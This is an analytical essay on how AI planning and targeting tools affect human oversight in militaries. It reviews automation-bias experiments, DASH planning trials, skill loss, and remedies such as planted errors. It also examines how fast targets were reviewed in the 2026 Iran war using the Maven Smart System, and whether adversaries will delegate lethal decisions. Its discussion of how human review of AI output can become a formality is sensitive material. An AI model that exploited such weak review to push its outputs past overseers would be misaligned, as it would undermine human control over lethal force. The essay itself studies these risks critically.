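The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. However, the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser and were not necessarily better at spotting wrong advice. Officers told that a planning tool scored 97 percent might likewise trust it more, even in weather that the tool does not account for.

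The cadets were better at identifying aircraft to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is about what guessing would achieve, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The results are encouraging about future officers, but they cannot show that West Point's training made the difference.

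The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct, and participants who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting advice. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked only at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis. For the cadets, the expected number is 524 and the analysis has 516.

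Better evidence of under-trust comes from medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. The physicians evidently either failed to get good advice from the model or did not take it.

Other medical experiments show people trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

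| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with no advice.

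The evidence on whether language models cause automation bias is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, which suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot. But the trial did not include deliberate chatbot errors, so it cannot show how many the physicians would have caught.

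### What carries over to a planning staff

These percentages can't be used to predict how often a military staff would approve a bad plan. Participants in the experiment had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, while a staff may have hours to discuss a plan that can be sound in some ways and weak in others. Several people usually read a plan, and at Fort Polk the section chiefs caught the software's mistakes in a brigade's draft orders. However, having several readers offers less protection than it seems to if each assumes that another has checked details such as fuel.

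The radiologists are probably more like planners than the public is, because they were professionals doing familiar work. But the suggestions they saw were wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, ten times the error rate of the best DASH-3 tool. If rare errors are harder to catch, a staff using a very good tool might be worse at catching them than the radiologists were.

The general patterns are more likely to carry over than the numbers. People rely on advice more when a task is difficult and when they are not good at it, and they become less vigilant after a run of correct answers. This would all apply to a junior battle manager dealing with an unfamiliar problem in space or cyberspace. However, the experiments measured short sessions, and none followed a staff that had used the same tool every day for a year.

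### A reviewer with 100 plans

Suppose software produces 100 plans, 97 good and three bad. An attentive reviewer catches 50 percent of the bad plans but rejects 5 percent of the good ones. A less attentive reviewer catches 10 percent of the bad plans and rejects 1 percent of the good ones. The table gives averages over many such batches, so it includes fractions of a plan.

| Review | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Bad share of approved plans |
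|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Attentive | 92.15 | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Less attentive | 96.03 | 2.7 | 2.7% |

The attentive reviewer nearly halves the rate of bad plans. That reviewer also rejects about five good plans in every 100, which matters little if the software can supply another in seconds. The less attentive reviewer barely reduces the rate of bad plans, although both arrangements formally have a human in the loop who must approve every plan before anyone carries it out.

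A headquarters could easily miss the difference. Each reviewer is ten times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one, so in both cases about three-quarters of the rejected plans were good. A supervisor who examined only the rejections would conclude that the two reviewers were equally discerning. The reviewers differ in how many bad plans they approved, and to find that out, the headquarters would have to recheck the approved plans or wait to see which ones fail.

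Review matters most when the software makes more errors than usual. If cloud covers the target area and the program fails to account for it, perhaps 30 percent of its plans will be bad. The attentive reviewer would reduce that to 18 percent, and the less attentive one to only 28 percent. An enemy could cause such failures on purpose by learning what misleads the software.

Even with poor review, the software may still do better than people working without it. In DASH-3, 52 percent of the plans that people made without the software were not viable, so a careless reviewer with the best tool would still have approved far fewer bad plans than those people wrote. But the figures undermine the claim that an armed force can safely use a flawed tool because a person approves everything. Safety depends on how many bad plans that person catches, which someone has to measure.

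### Rising trust in the DASH experiments

The Air Force presented growing trust as one of the successes of DASH-3. Henley reported that many operators were sceptical at first, but that their trust "steadily increased" as they saw how quickly the tools generated viable solutions. Lieutenant Nguyen said her trust grew because the outputs were a good, if not perfect, foundation. Colonel Ohlund listed building trust with operators among the aims for later rounds. In September, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions.

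The Air Force has good reason to want this trust, because a sound tool doesn't help planners who won't use it. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass systems whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. The rise in trust during DASH-3 may also have been justified, since the developers were improving the tools throughout the two weeks. But Nguyen also praised the tools for being easy to use and saving time, and neither quality makes a plan more likely to work. Her remark that the outputs were not perfect is more reassuring, because it suggests she was still judging them.

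To find out whether trust tracked accuracy, the organisers would need to record operators' decisions on each plan and compare them with the graders' verdict. Two groups might both approve 95 percent of good plans, while one approves 95 percent of bad plans and the other 40 percent. If 97 plans in 100 are good, the first group approves 95 percent of all plans and the second about 93 percent. Counting approvals, or asking operators whether they trusted the tool, would barely distinguish the two groups.

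DASH-3 may already have produced some of the necessary data. Seven teams brought tools, which presumably differed in quality, and the organisers rotated operators through the experiment. If operators rated their trust in each tool, the Air Force could check whether they trusted the more accurate tools more. It could also ask operators, before they see a plan's grade, to estimate the chance that the plan is viable. If their estimates are accurate, about 80 percent of the plans they give an 80 percent chance should pass. Or it could add cloud over a target and see whether operators approve fewer infrared weapons. The Air Force has not published any such comparison.

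### Losing the ability to judge a plan

A reviewer needs to know what a good plan looks like, and most officers have learned this by writing plans that other people criticised. If software does the drafting, experienced officers may get out of practice, and new officers may never acquire the skill. The second problem could take years to appear, because officers who learned to plan by hand would supervise the first tools, and the results might look excellent until those officers retired.

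*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of automation weakens the abilities people need to oversee it, including critical thinking, so AI agents undermine the oversight that their safe use depends on. It is a position paper about AI agents in general that draws on earlier research in several fields, and it does not measure effects on military planners.

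In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) apply a similar argument to generals. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general and theorist of war, believed that a commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly see what matters most in a confused situation. He thought it was partly a natural talent, but that commanders developed it through education, experience and making decisions under uncertainty. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a commander who regularly defers to software gets less of this practice. They are therefore less concerned with whether the machine gives better recommendations in a particular case than with whether years of relying on it change the commander.

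They add that similar models could lead many commanders to miss the same deception, and that software may hide political choices from them. Both dangers would make independent judgement more valuable just as commanders were getting less practice at it.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat overstate parts of their case. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were clearly wrong. The most junior radiologists did about that badly, but the West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often. They also write that the benefit of combining people with AI degrades as soon as people stop actively checking its output. This is not always true, because carelessly approving a very good tool's plans can still beat planning without it. Research on expert judgement also suggests that generals fight too few wars to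 develop reliable intuition, so they may have less of it to lose.

Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers have to interpret even ordinary doctrine before they can apply it, so the worry about learning holds whether or not generals have a special kind of insight. An officer who works out what the doctrine means for a particular river crossing has to reconstruct the circumstances, and so comes to understand the decision. If a language model supplies the answer, the officer may skip that work and approve a decision without understanding it.

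Medical teachers have the same concern about trainees who treat language models as "answer engines." *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that some warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured support from a model can improve immediate diagnostic performance, while its convenience may discourage people from forming their own hypotheses. Better performance with the tool therefore does not show that trainees are learning, and teachers would have to retest them without it to find out.

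Supporters of AI can reply that it may give officers much more practice than they get now. Large war games need many people to play the enemy, the allies and the higher headquarters, so an officer may take part in only a few. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force has asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent every entity in a game and respond in real time. The agents could play against each other, against people, or alongside people. An officer might then fight the same campaign ten times in a week and see how ten different decisions turned out.

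This is a strong reply if the officer makes the decisions. However, Eliahu Niewood, a senior Air Force official, said in November 2026 that the service plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both the American and the enemy side. Officers who let software choose their plans in the game will mostly practise approving them. Niewood also said that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate," though he thought that simulated commanders might help. Clausewitz thought *coup d'œil* was for dealing with this kind of uncertainty. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* accepts that new training tools can expose officers to more complex situations, but warns that some settings will teach "the wrong reflexes."

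An army could cheaply test whether planners will lose more skill from drafting less than they gain from playing more wargames. Once a year, it could have two comparable groups of officers, one that uses AI every day and one that does not, plan an operation without AI. Graders would score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If only the daily AI users got worse, that would be good evidence of skill loss.

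### Drafting first, planted errors and displayed uncertainty

One remedy is to have planners draft their own plan before they see the machine's. A planner who has already noticed the cloud over a target is more likely to question a recommendation to use an infrared weapon, and drafting maintains planning skill. The evidence is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that the best designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. In both aircraft experiments, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, and most of them kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments did not measure how much answering beforehand helped.

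Planners who drafted every plan themselves would also lose the speed that makes the software attractive. If drafting takes 19 minutes, as it typically did in DASH-3, drafting plans for a random tenth of tasks would add an average of about two minutes per task. On the other tasks, a planner could briefly list what any plan must get right, such as the weather and the fuel, before opening the software's version. Some planners may become attached to their own drafts and reject better ones, so a headquarters should count how often planners wrongly reject the software's plans as well as how often they wrongly accept them.

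A headquarters could measure how many errors its staff catches by planting flawed plans, which could also show whether a commander is still choosing. A supervisor would have to remove any planted plans that the reviewers missed before anyone acted on them. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. With a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, a headquarters would need about 1,000 plans to encounter 30 real errors, and would need another way to identify them all. It could instead plant 30 errors in a few weeks of training. If reviewers caught 15, the estimated catch rate would be 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 32 to 68 percent.

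Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by giving them more errors to find. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more mistakes with consistently accurate automation supports this idea, though it doesn't come from a test of planted errors in military planning. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, because a reviewer who becomes good at spotting aircraft without enough fuel may still miss that a plan relies on a sensor that cannot see through cloud. Too many planted errors could also teach reviewers to distrust a good tool.

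Software could instead display a confidence score for each plan, so that reviewers know where to look. The West Point results suggest that future officers would use such information, since the cadets relied more on an adviser that they believed had been well tested. That belief made little difference in the public sample, so some users may need training. The scores also have to be accurate. If the program does not account for cloud, its scores will be too high on a cloudy day, and displaying them would make automation bias worse. It might help more to list which data the software used and which it lacked, since a note such as "weather not considered" would show the reviewer what to check.

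Language models can easily explain their recommendations, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. For example, a clear account of why an aircraft should approach from the south can be persuasive even if it leaves out the missile battery there. Explanations can still be useful, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reasonably argues that they can help physicians verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

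Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should do more to help users check AI output. Companies and governments often tell users to double-check it, but the software rarely gives them a practical way to do so. A planning tool might let the reviewer change the weather input and see whether the recommendation changes. If the tool still recommended the infrared weapon under thick cloud, the reviewer would notice the fault in seconds.

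Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would start with military academies. They want officers to write down the reasoning behind their decisions, and colleagues to routinely challenge AI-supported plans. They also want commands to keep records of possible bias and to be able to work without the software. They have not tested these proposals. Written reasoning would be of little use if officers asked a language model to write it, so academies would also have to question them in person. The case for practicing without the software is stronger, because headquarters already need that practice in case an enemy cuts their connections.

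## The speed of AI-assisted targeting

The time pressure that weakens human review became an urgent concern in 2026, when the United States, with help from AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran. The time people had to check each target depends on which steps the software shortened, how many people did the checking, and how much of it they had done before the war.

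### Steps that AI shortens

AI first saved time in the search for targets, at the start of the kill chain. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that analysts once spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Under Project Maven, which began in 2017, engineers built models to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

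Language models can now also do some of the analyst's writing. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped design the US military's AI policy, explained the change to Lee (2026) in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. In about 2019, a model could count 20 people in a drone image. A newer one can add that none of them were there the day before and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a certain range. Allen called this output almost a first draft of an intelligence report. Software can also work out which aircraft or artillery are close enough to strike and recommend one, much as the DASH-2 tools did.

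The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project, combines the later steps. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that officers used to log targets in Excel, illustrate them in PowerPoint and attach their analysis in Word before sending everything to a commander. According to Feldstein, in the Iran war Maven ranked targets, generated coordinates, recommended weapons and drafted "automated legal justifications." The package then went to a commander for approval, and the whole process took "four clicks." Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also reports that AI helped to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages.

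Some of the removed steps did nothing to make strikes safer. For example, an officer retyping a coordinate from a spreadsheet onto a slide may get a digit wrong. But Feldstein points out that other delays were deliberate checkpoints, such as a required sign-off before a target could move to the next phase.

Faster computers help with only part of the checking. To verify a target, someone has to confirm that the software identified the object correctly and that the evidence is recent, which may mean waiting for a new image. A military lawyer has to look for reasons against a strike as well as for it, so an automated justification covers at most half of the legal review. Software can almost instantly estimate how far a blast will reach, but the harm to civilians also depends on who is nearby. If a street is empty most of the week but crowded on Friday evenings, the staff needs to have observed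 it on a Friday evening. AI can find the pattern in old video, but only if a drone recorded the street at those times.

Faster analysis can give a commander more time to decide. Suppose a missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes, and a weapon needs four minutes to reach it. If the analysis takes 15 minutes, the commander has one minute to decide. If software cuts the analysis to three minutes, the commander has up to 13 minutes. The commander could use that time to ask for another look at the image, or could strike at once and move on to the next launcher.

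Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a data system called the War Data Platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds." He did not say what a targeting timeline includes. It can't include the whole kill chain, because a bomb or missile usually takes longer than seconds just to reach its target. The figure presumably covers some part of the analysis, and it doesn't show how long anyone spent deciding.

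### What officials have confirmed about the Iran war

Stanley put the total at "upwards of 13,000 targets." Feldstein said at an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that these strikes took place over about 38 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) gives the same number but says the military reportedly "selected" the targets in that time. These claims differ because a force can strike in one day targets that its analysts selected over several years.

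Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools." The most specific official statement came in June, when Stanley said in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit about a power plant that Maven had enabled US forces to deploy more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic, and C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) places the 96 hours at the start of the war.

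The declaration credited the "Grok Gov Model," a government version of the Grok chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The government filed the declaration to support a motion to dismiss a suit against a Musk-owned plant in Mississippi that powers Grok's data centers, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. This is no reason to doubt the number of targets, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the credit given to Grok. A month earlier, Stanley had praised Maven at length in a written statement to the House without mentioning Grok.

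Other writers name Anthropic's Claude instead. Feldstein wrote in May that Claude powered Maven "for now," and Kane and Chaudhry also reported that Central Command used it. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic in February over the company's proposed safeguards, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes Claude as the model that Maven used before the government turned to other suppliers. Both models could have been running in the same week on different jobs, but the public accounts do not specify which model did what.

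They also don't show how much of the work AI did. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the system takes in about 170 sources of information. Its core is still AI models that detect, classify and track objects, but Shanahan thought it fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software that links and combines records. Officials could truthfully say that Maven "enabled" a strike whether a model found the target in drone video that morning or analysts chose it years earlier and used Maven only to assign an aircraft to it.

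Congress did not seem to know much more. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that he lacked the detail to say whether a person always approved strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to a CNN report on ABC17 News. This could be true even if an officer spent only ten seconds reviewing each target. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

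### How long people had for each target

A single reviewer working for 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. The table gives the same calculation for the other published figures.

| Rate | One target at a time | 20 teams in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
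| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour (a 2024 goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The answer depends almost entirely on the number of teams, which the Pentagon has not published. Keeping 20 teams on duty around the clock would require at least 40 teams working 12-hour shifts, which is plausible for a large command.

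Critics of the campaign often say that officers had about 70 seconds per target. The number seems to come from the last row of the table. Feldstein reports that in 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or "one decision every 72 seconds," which is correct only if 20 people decide in parallel. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that a force making 1,000 strikes in a day has approximately 70 seconds for each. The actual figure is 86 seconds, and it assumes that one person reviews every target. Neither number measures what officers did in the Iran war.

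But extra teams do not help at every step. Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a nominated target. A general who spent two hours going through 1,000 targets would have about seven seconds for each. More likely, the general would approve most of them in groups, rely on the staff's work and look closely at the difficult ones. Shanahan expected most conversations about approving targets to be brief, with extremely sensitive targets going up to a four-star commander, the defense secretary or the White House. Commanders worked from lists before AI too, so spending a few seconds on each target does not by itself show that scrutiny has fallen, though it does mean that the general depends heavily on the staff.

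Checking targets before the war makes an even bigger difference. If a thorough check takes one team two hours, 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours. Starting on the first morning of the war, a headquarters would need about 83 teams on duty at once to finish within a day. Four teams working ten-hour days could do the same job in the 50 days beforehand. Someone should still recheck each target just before the strike, since the evidence may be out of date. At ten minutes per target, these rechecks would occupy seven teams for the first 24 hours.

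Military staffs vet deliberate targets in advance, whereas they find dynamic targets during the fighting. American planners had known about Iran's air defences and missile bases for years, so many of the opening day's targets were probably deliberate. Shanahan spoke of a "standing target deck" from which commanders can approve strikes quickly. He said a dynamic target could go from discovery to approval in less than ten minutes.

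The slower pace later in the war did not necessarily bring more scrutiny. If the first day accounted for 1,000 strikes, the remaining 12,000 averaged about 324 a day. Feldstein writes that planners had largely run out of high-value targets by the ceasefire, and Shanahan has seen commanders start demanding new targets after about two weeks of working through a prepared list. A target struck in the fifth week may therefore have been studied far less than one struck in the first hour.

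The same averages cast some doubt on claims of an unprecedented tempo. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and it made more strikes in 100 hours than in the first six months of its campaign against the Islamic State. A thousand strikes a day for 38 days would have come to 38,000. The campaign against the Islamic State is also easy to outpace, because it targeted a militia living among civilians rather than a country's armed forces.

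The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer comparison. Feldstein reports that 2,000 people working around the clock generated about 20,000 strikes in that war. If those strikes fell within the roughly six weeks of major combat, they averaged nearly 500 a day, compared with about 340 in Iran. Feldstein also quotes the journalist Katrina Manson's claim that the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven. The Iraq average is hard to reconcile with that claim, though strikes and targets may not be quite the same unit.

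The number of people seems to have changed more than the pace. According to Feldstein, by 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven could handle the volume of work that had occupied 2,000. The average number of strikes per soldier would have risen from ten to 1,000. If the software took over only searching and typing, the soldiers might have as much time to think about each target as their predecessors did, but those tasks would need to have made up 99 percent of the work.

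The Pentagon could resolve much of this from its own records. Software such as Maven can log when an officer opened a target's file, how long it stayed open, how old the newest evidence was and what the officer decided. Publishing even the median review times for deliberate and dynamic targets, and the share of targets that reviewers rejected, would help.

### The case for speed

General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to help select targets because his forces collected more information on terrorist groups than they could process. He told Task & Purpose that they often left a lot of it "on the floor" because they had too few analysts and too little processing capacity. Unread intelligence can include evidence that a building is a clinic or a weapons store, so a staff that gets through more of it could avoid some bad strikes as well as find more targets.

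Shanahan would like AI to be a second and third check, for example by pointing out that a public map shows a school where the military's database lists a barracks. He had hoped for years that automation would give analysts "a little bit more time back in their lives to review things," but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was no longer sure it would, because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

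Suppose a team needs 60 minutes to prepare a target and 20 to review it, so it completes nine in a 12-hour shift. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the time available for review depends on how many targets the commander wants. If the commander still wants nine, the team can review each for 70 minutes. If the commander wants 24, the team can still spend 20 minutes reviewing each one. If the commander demands 48, the review shrinks to five minutes.

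Speed is easiest to defend when it protects a crew. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described such a tool to senators. People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A team of nine used AI "bots" to convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in 20 minutes, far enough to take it over a missile battery.

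Conley said the military had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft, but he gave no number. Iran still shot down about two dozen Reaper drones, by Feldstein's count, and nobody outside the military can tell how many more it would have hit without the tool. Even so, the argument for acting quickly is much stronger for warning aircrews than for choosing targets, because a false warning may send a crew on an unnecessary detour, while a strike on the wrong target may kill people who had nothing to do with the war.

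In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, doubts that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents would be of much use against China. A staff fighting insurgents can sometimes watch one house for days, but in a war with China it might face hundreds of ships and launchers moving at once. Each launcher it failed to hit in time could fire on an American base. Slow targeting also leads to deaths in that kind of war, some of them civilian.

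Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, and that commanders must keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That is a sensible standard, but someone has to be able to tell from the outside whether an AI is supporting the kill chain or controlling it.

### Warnings at the September hearing

Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They were worried about weapons that choose their own targets, but also about software that identifies and recommends targets, because it cuts the time a person has to intervene, even when that person has the final say. On this view, Deptula's line between supporting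 and controlling can disappear even if the rules stay the same.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses for what appears to be the same hearing. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None was a serving officer or worked for a company that makes the software, so the hearing lacked the people best placed to say how long reviews take.

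Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, argued in his May article that a system which gives an officer only about 70 seconds to decide pushes the officer towards approval, even when confidence in the target is low. This is plausible whatever the exact time limit, and it does not depend on automation bias, since a hurried officer might approve a bad target without trusting the software.

Feldstein's main evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. He writes that an Israeli program called Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers sometimes had only 20 seconds to authorise a strike, and that the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. That would mean up to about 3,700 errors. Feldstein infers that thousands of civilians were wounded or killed by mistake, which may well be right but does not follow from these figures, because Israel did not necessarily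 attack everyone on the list. The error rate also cannot simply be applied to Iran, because Lavender was used to pick militants out of a civilian population, which is much harder than recognising a radar site.

Nobody has published an error rate for Maven in Iran. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Current models are surely better than the much older ones tested, but the drop in snow is another example of a system performing far worse in bad weather than its average score suggests.

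The damage in Iran does not show how accurate the software is either. Feldstein cites a New York Times investigation that verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, and rightly says that this raises urgent questions about Maven. But a strike on a legitimate target can damage a nearby clinic, and people can choose the wrong building without AI. Shanahan suspects that human error rather than AI led to the strike on a school in Minab. To separate these causes, investigators would have to find out whether each target first came from a person or a model.

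Just Security writes that AI could strain the military's assessments of civilian harm by increasing the number of operations, and that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for those assessments. Fewer people may therefore be available to investigate strikes, which is one of the strongest arguments against a higher tempo. If a force carries out three times as many strikes and investigates fewer of them, it will take longer to notice a recurring fault in its software or database, and will strike more targets in the meantime.

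Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for talks at the United Nations in June, observes that AI is also entering decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. An officer with a long queue of targets is under pressure to rely on a standard threshold to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that faster targeting makes it harder to remain certain of who the target is and to limit harm to others.

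Like Arquilla, Shanahan objects to judging a campaign by its rate of attacks. He questioned the purpose of "essentially bragging" about hitting 1,000 targets a day, when hitting the right ten might achieve more.

### Will adversaries delegate first?

Supporters of military AI often reply that the United States has no choice. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators in April, as Lee reported. A stronger version of the argument is that China and Russia will let machines make decisions about killing and will then act faster than any force that waits for people to decide, so the United States must do the same.

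Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, supports the first part. He told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. Such a weapon would be dangerous, but it would replace a sentry rather than a planner or commander. Landmines have killed people without a human decision for more than a century, and their use has never created pressure to automate headquarters.

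There is some evidence for Russia. Allen told Lee that Russia had used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine and was willing to introduce AI faster because it cared much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. The record of the September hearing includes an August New York Times article about a drone guided entirely by AI that killed three Ukrainians. These cases also involve individual weapons near the front.

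Iran fits Coffman's description poorly. Shanahan said that the thousands of cheap drones it launched had no AI as far as anyone could tell, and McAuliffe said that most flew preprogrammed routes. Iranian strikes still damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, according to investigations cited by Feldstein. Iran held out against the United States in 2026 with large numbers of simple weapons and a willingness to hit oil and gas facilities, and approving American strikes faster did not counter either.

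China matters most to the argument, and its military's published position contradicts Coffman. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of China's top military body. The newspaper regularly states that AI may sort data and draft options, while the commander makes the final decision and bears responsibility for it. Lim found 45 articles explicitly making this claim in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

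Part of that increase reflects more writing about AI. The newspaper's articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share affirming the commander's authority rose only from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. The position has therefore held steady. Lim used keyword searches and is careful about what they can establish. An official newspaper shows what the institution is prepared to endorse, which may differ from what officers believe or what the army does. The newspaper's position also allows commanders to delegate limited tasks to machines as long as they can step in.

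Chinese practice may be moving away from the official line. Lim cites Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust their chain of command and may hope that AI will compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the Chinese military with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and he has never commanded troops in the field.

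Lim infers that the purges and the purchases are parts of one gamble, in which Xi removes commanders he distrusts and looks to machines to make up for the loss. The purchases do not prove this, because every large military, including the American one, is buying decision-support software, and purchase orders do not specify who will approve strikes. But a leader with few trusted generals has a motive to rely on software, and a newspaper's assurances would not prevent him from doing so.

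If Xi does so, China may not become the efficient opponent that the race argument assumes. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that relies on their reports will plan with forces that do not exist. Lim notes that the danger is much smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that recognise targets in images. China could therefore become very quick at finding American ships while its campaign planning remained poor.

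If an adversary does gain speed by delegating to AI, though, how the United States should respond depends on the task. Even Arquilla would let AI defend ships against drone swarms on its own, and a crew under attack may have only seconds to respond. Choosing which bridges and headquarters to bomb next week has no such deadline, even if the enemy is moving faster. Strikes on mobile launchers fall between these cases because minutes count, but the 12 minutes saved by faster analysis in the earlier example would matter far more than the one minute a commander needs to approve the strike.

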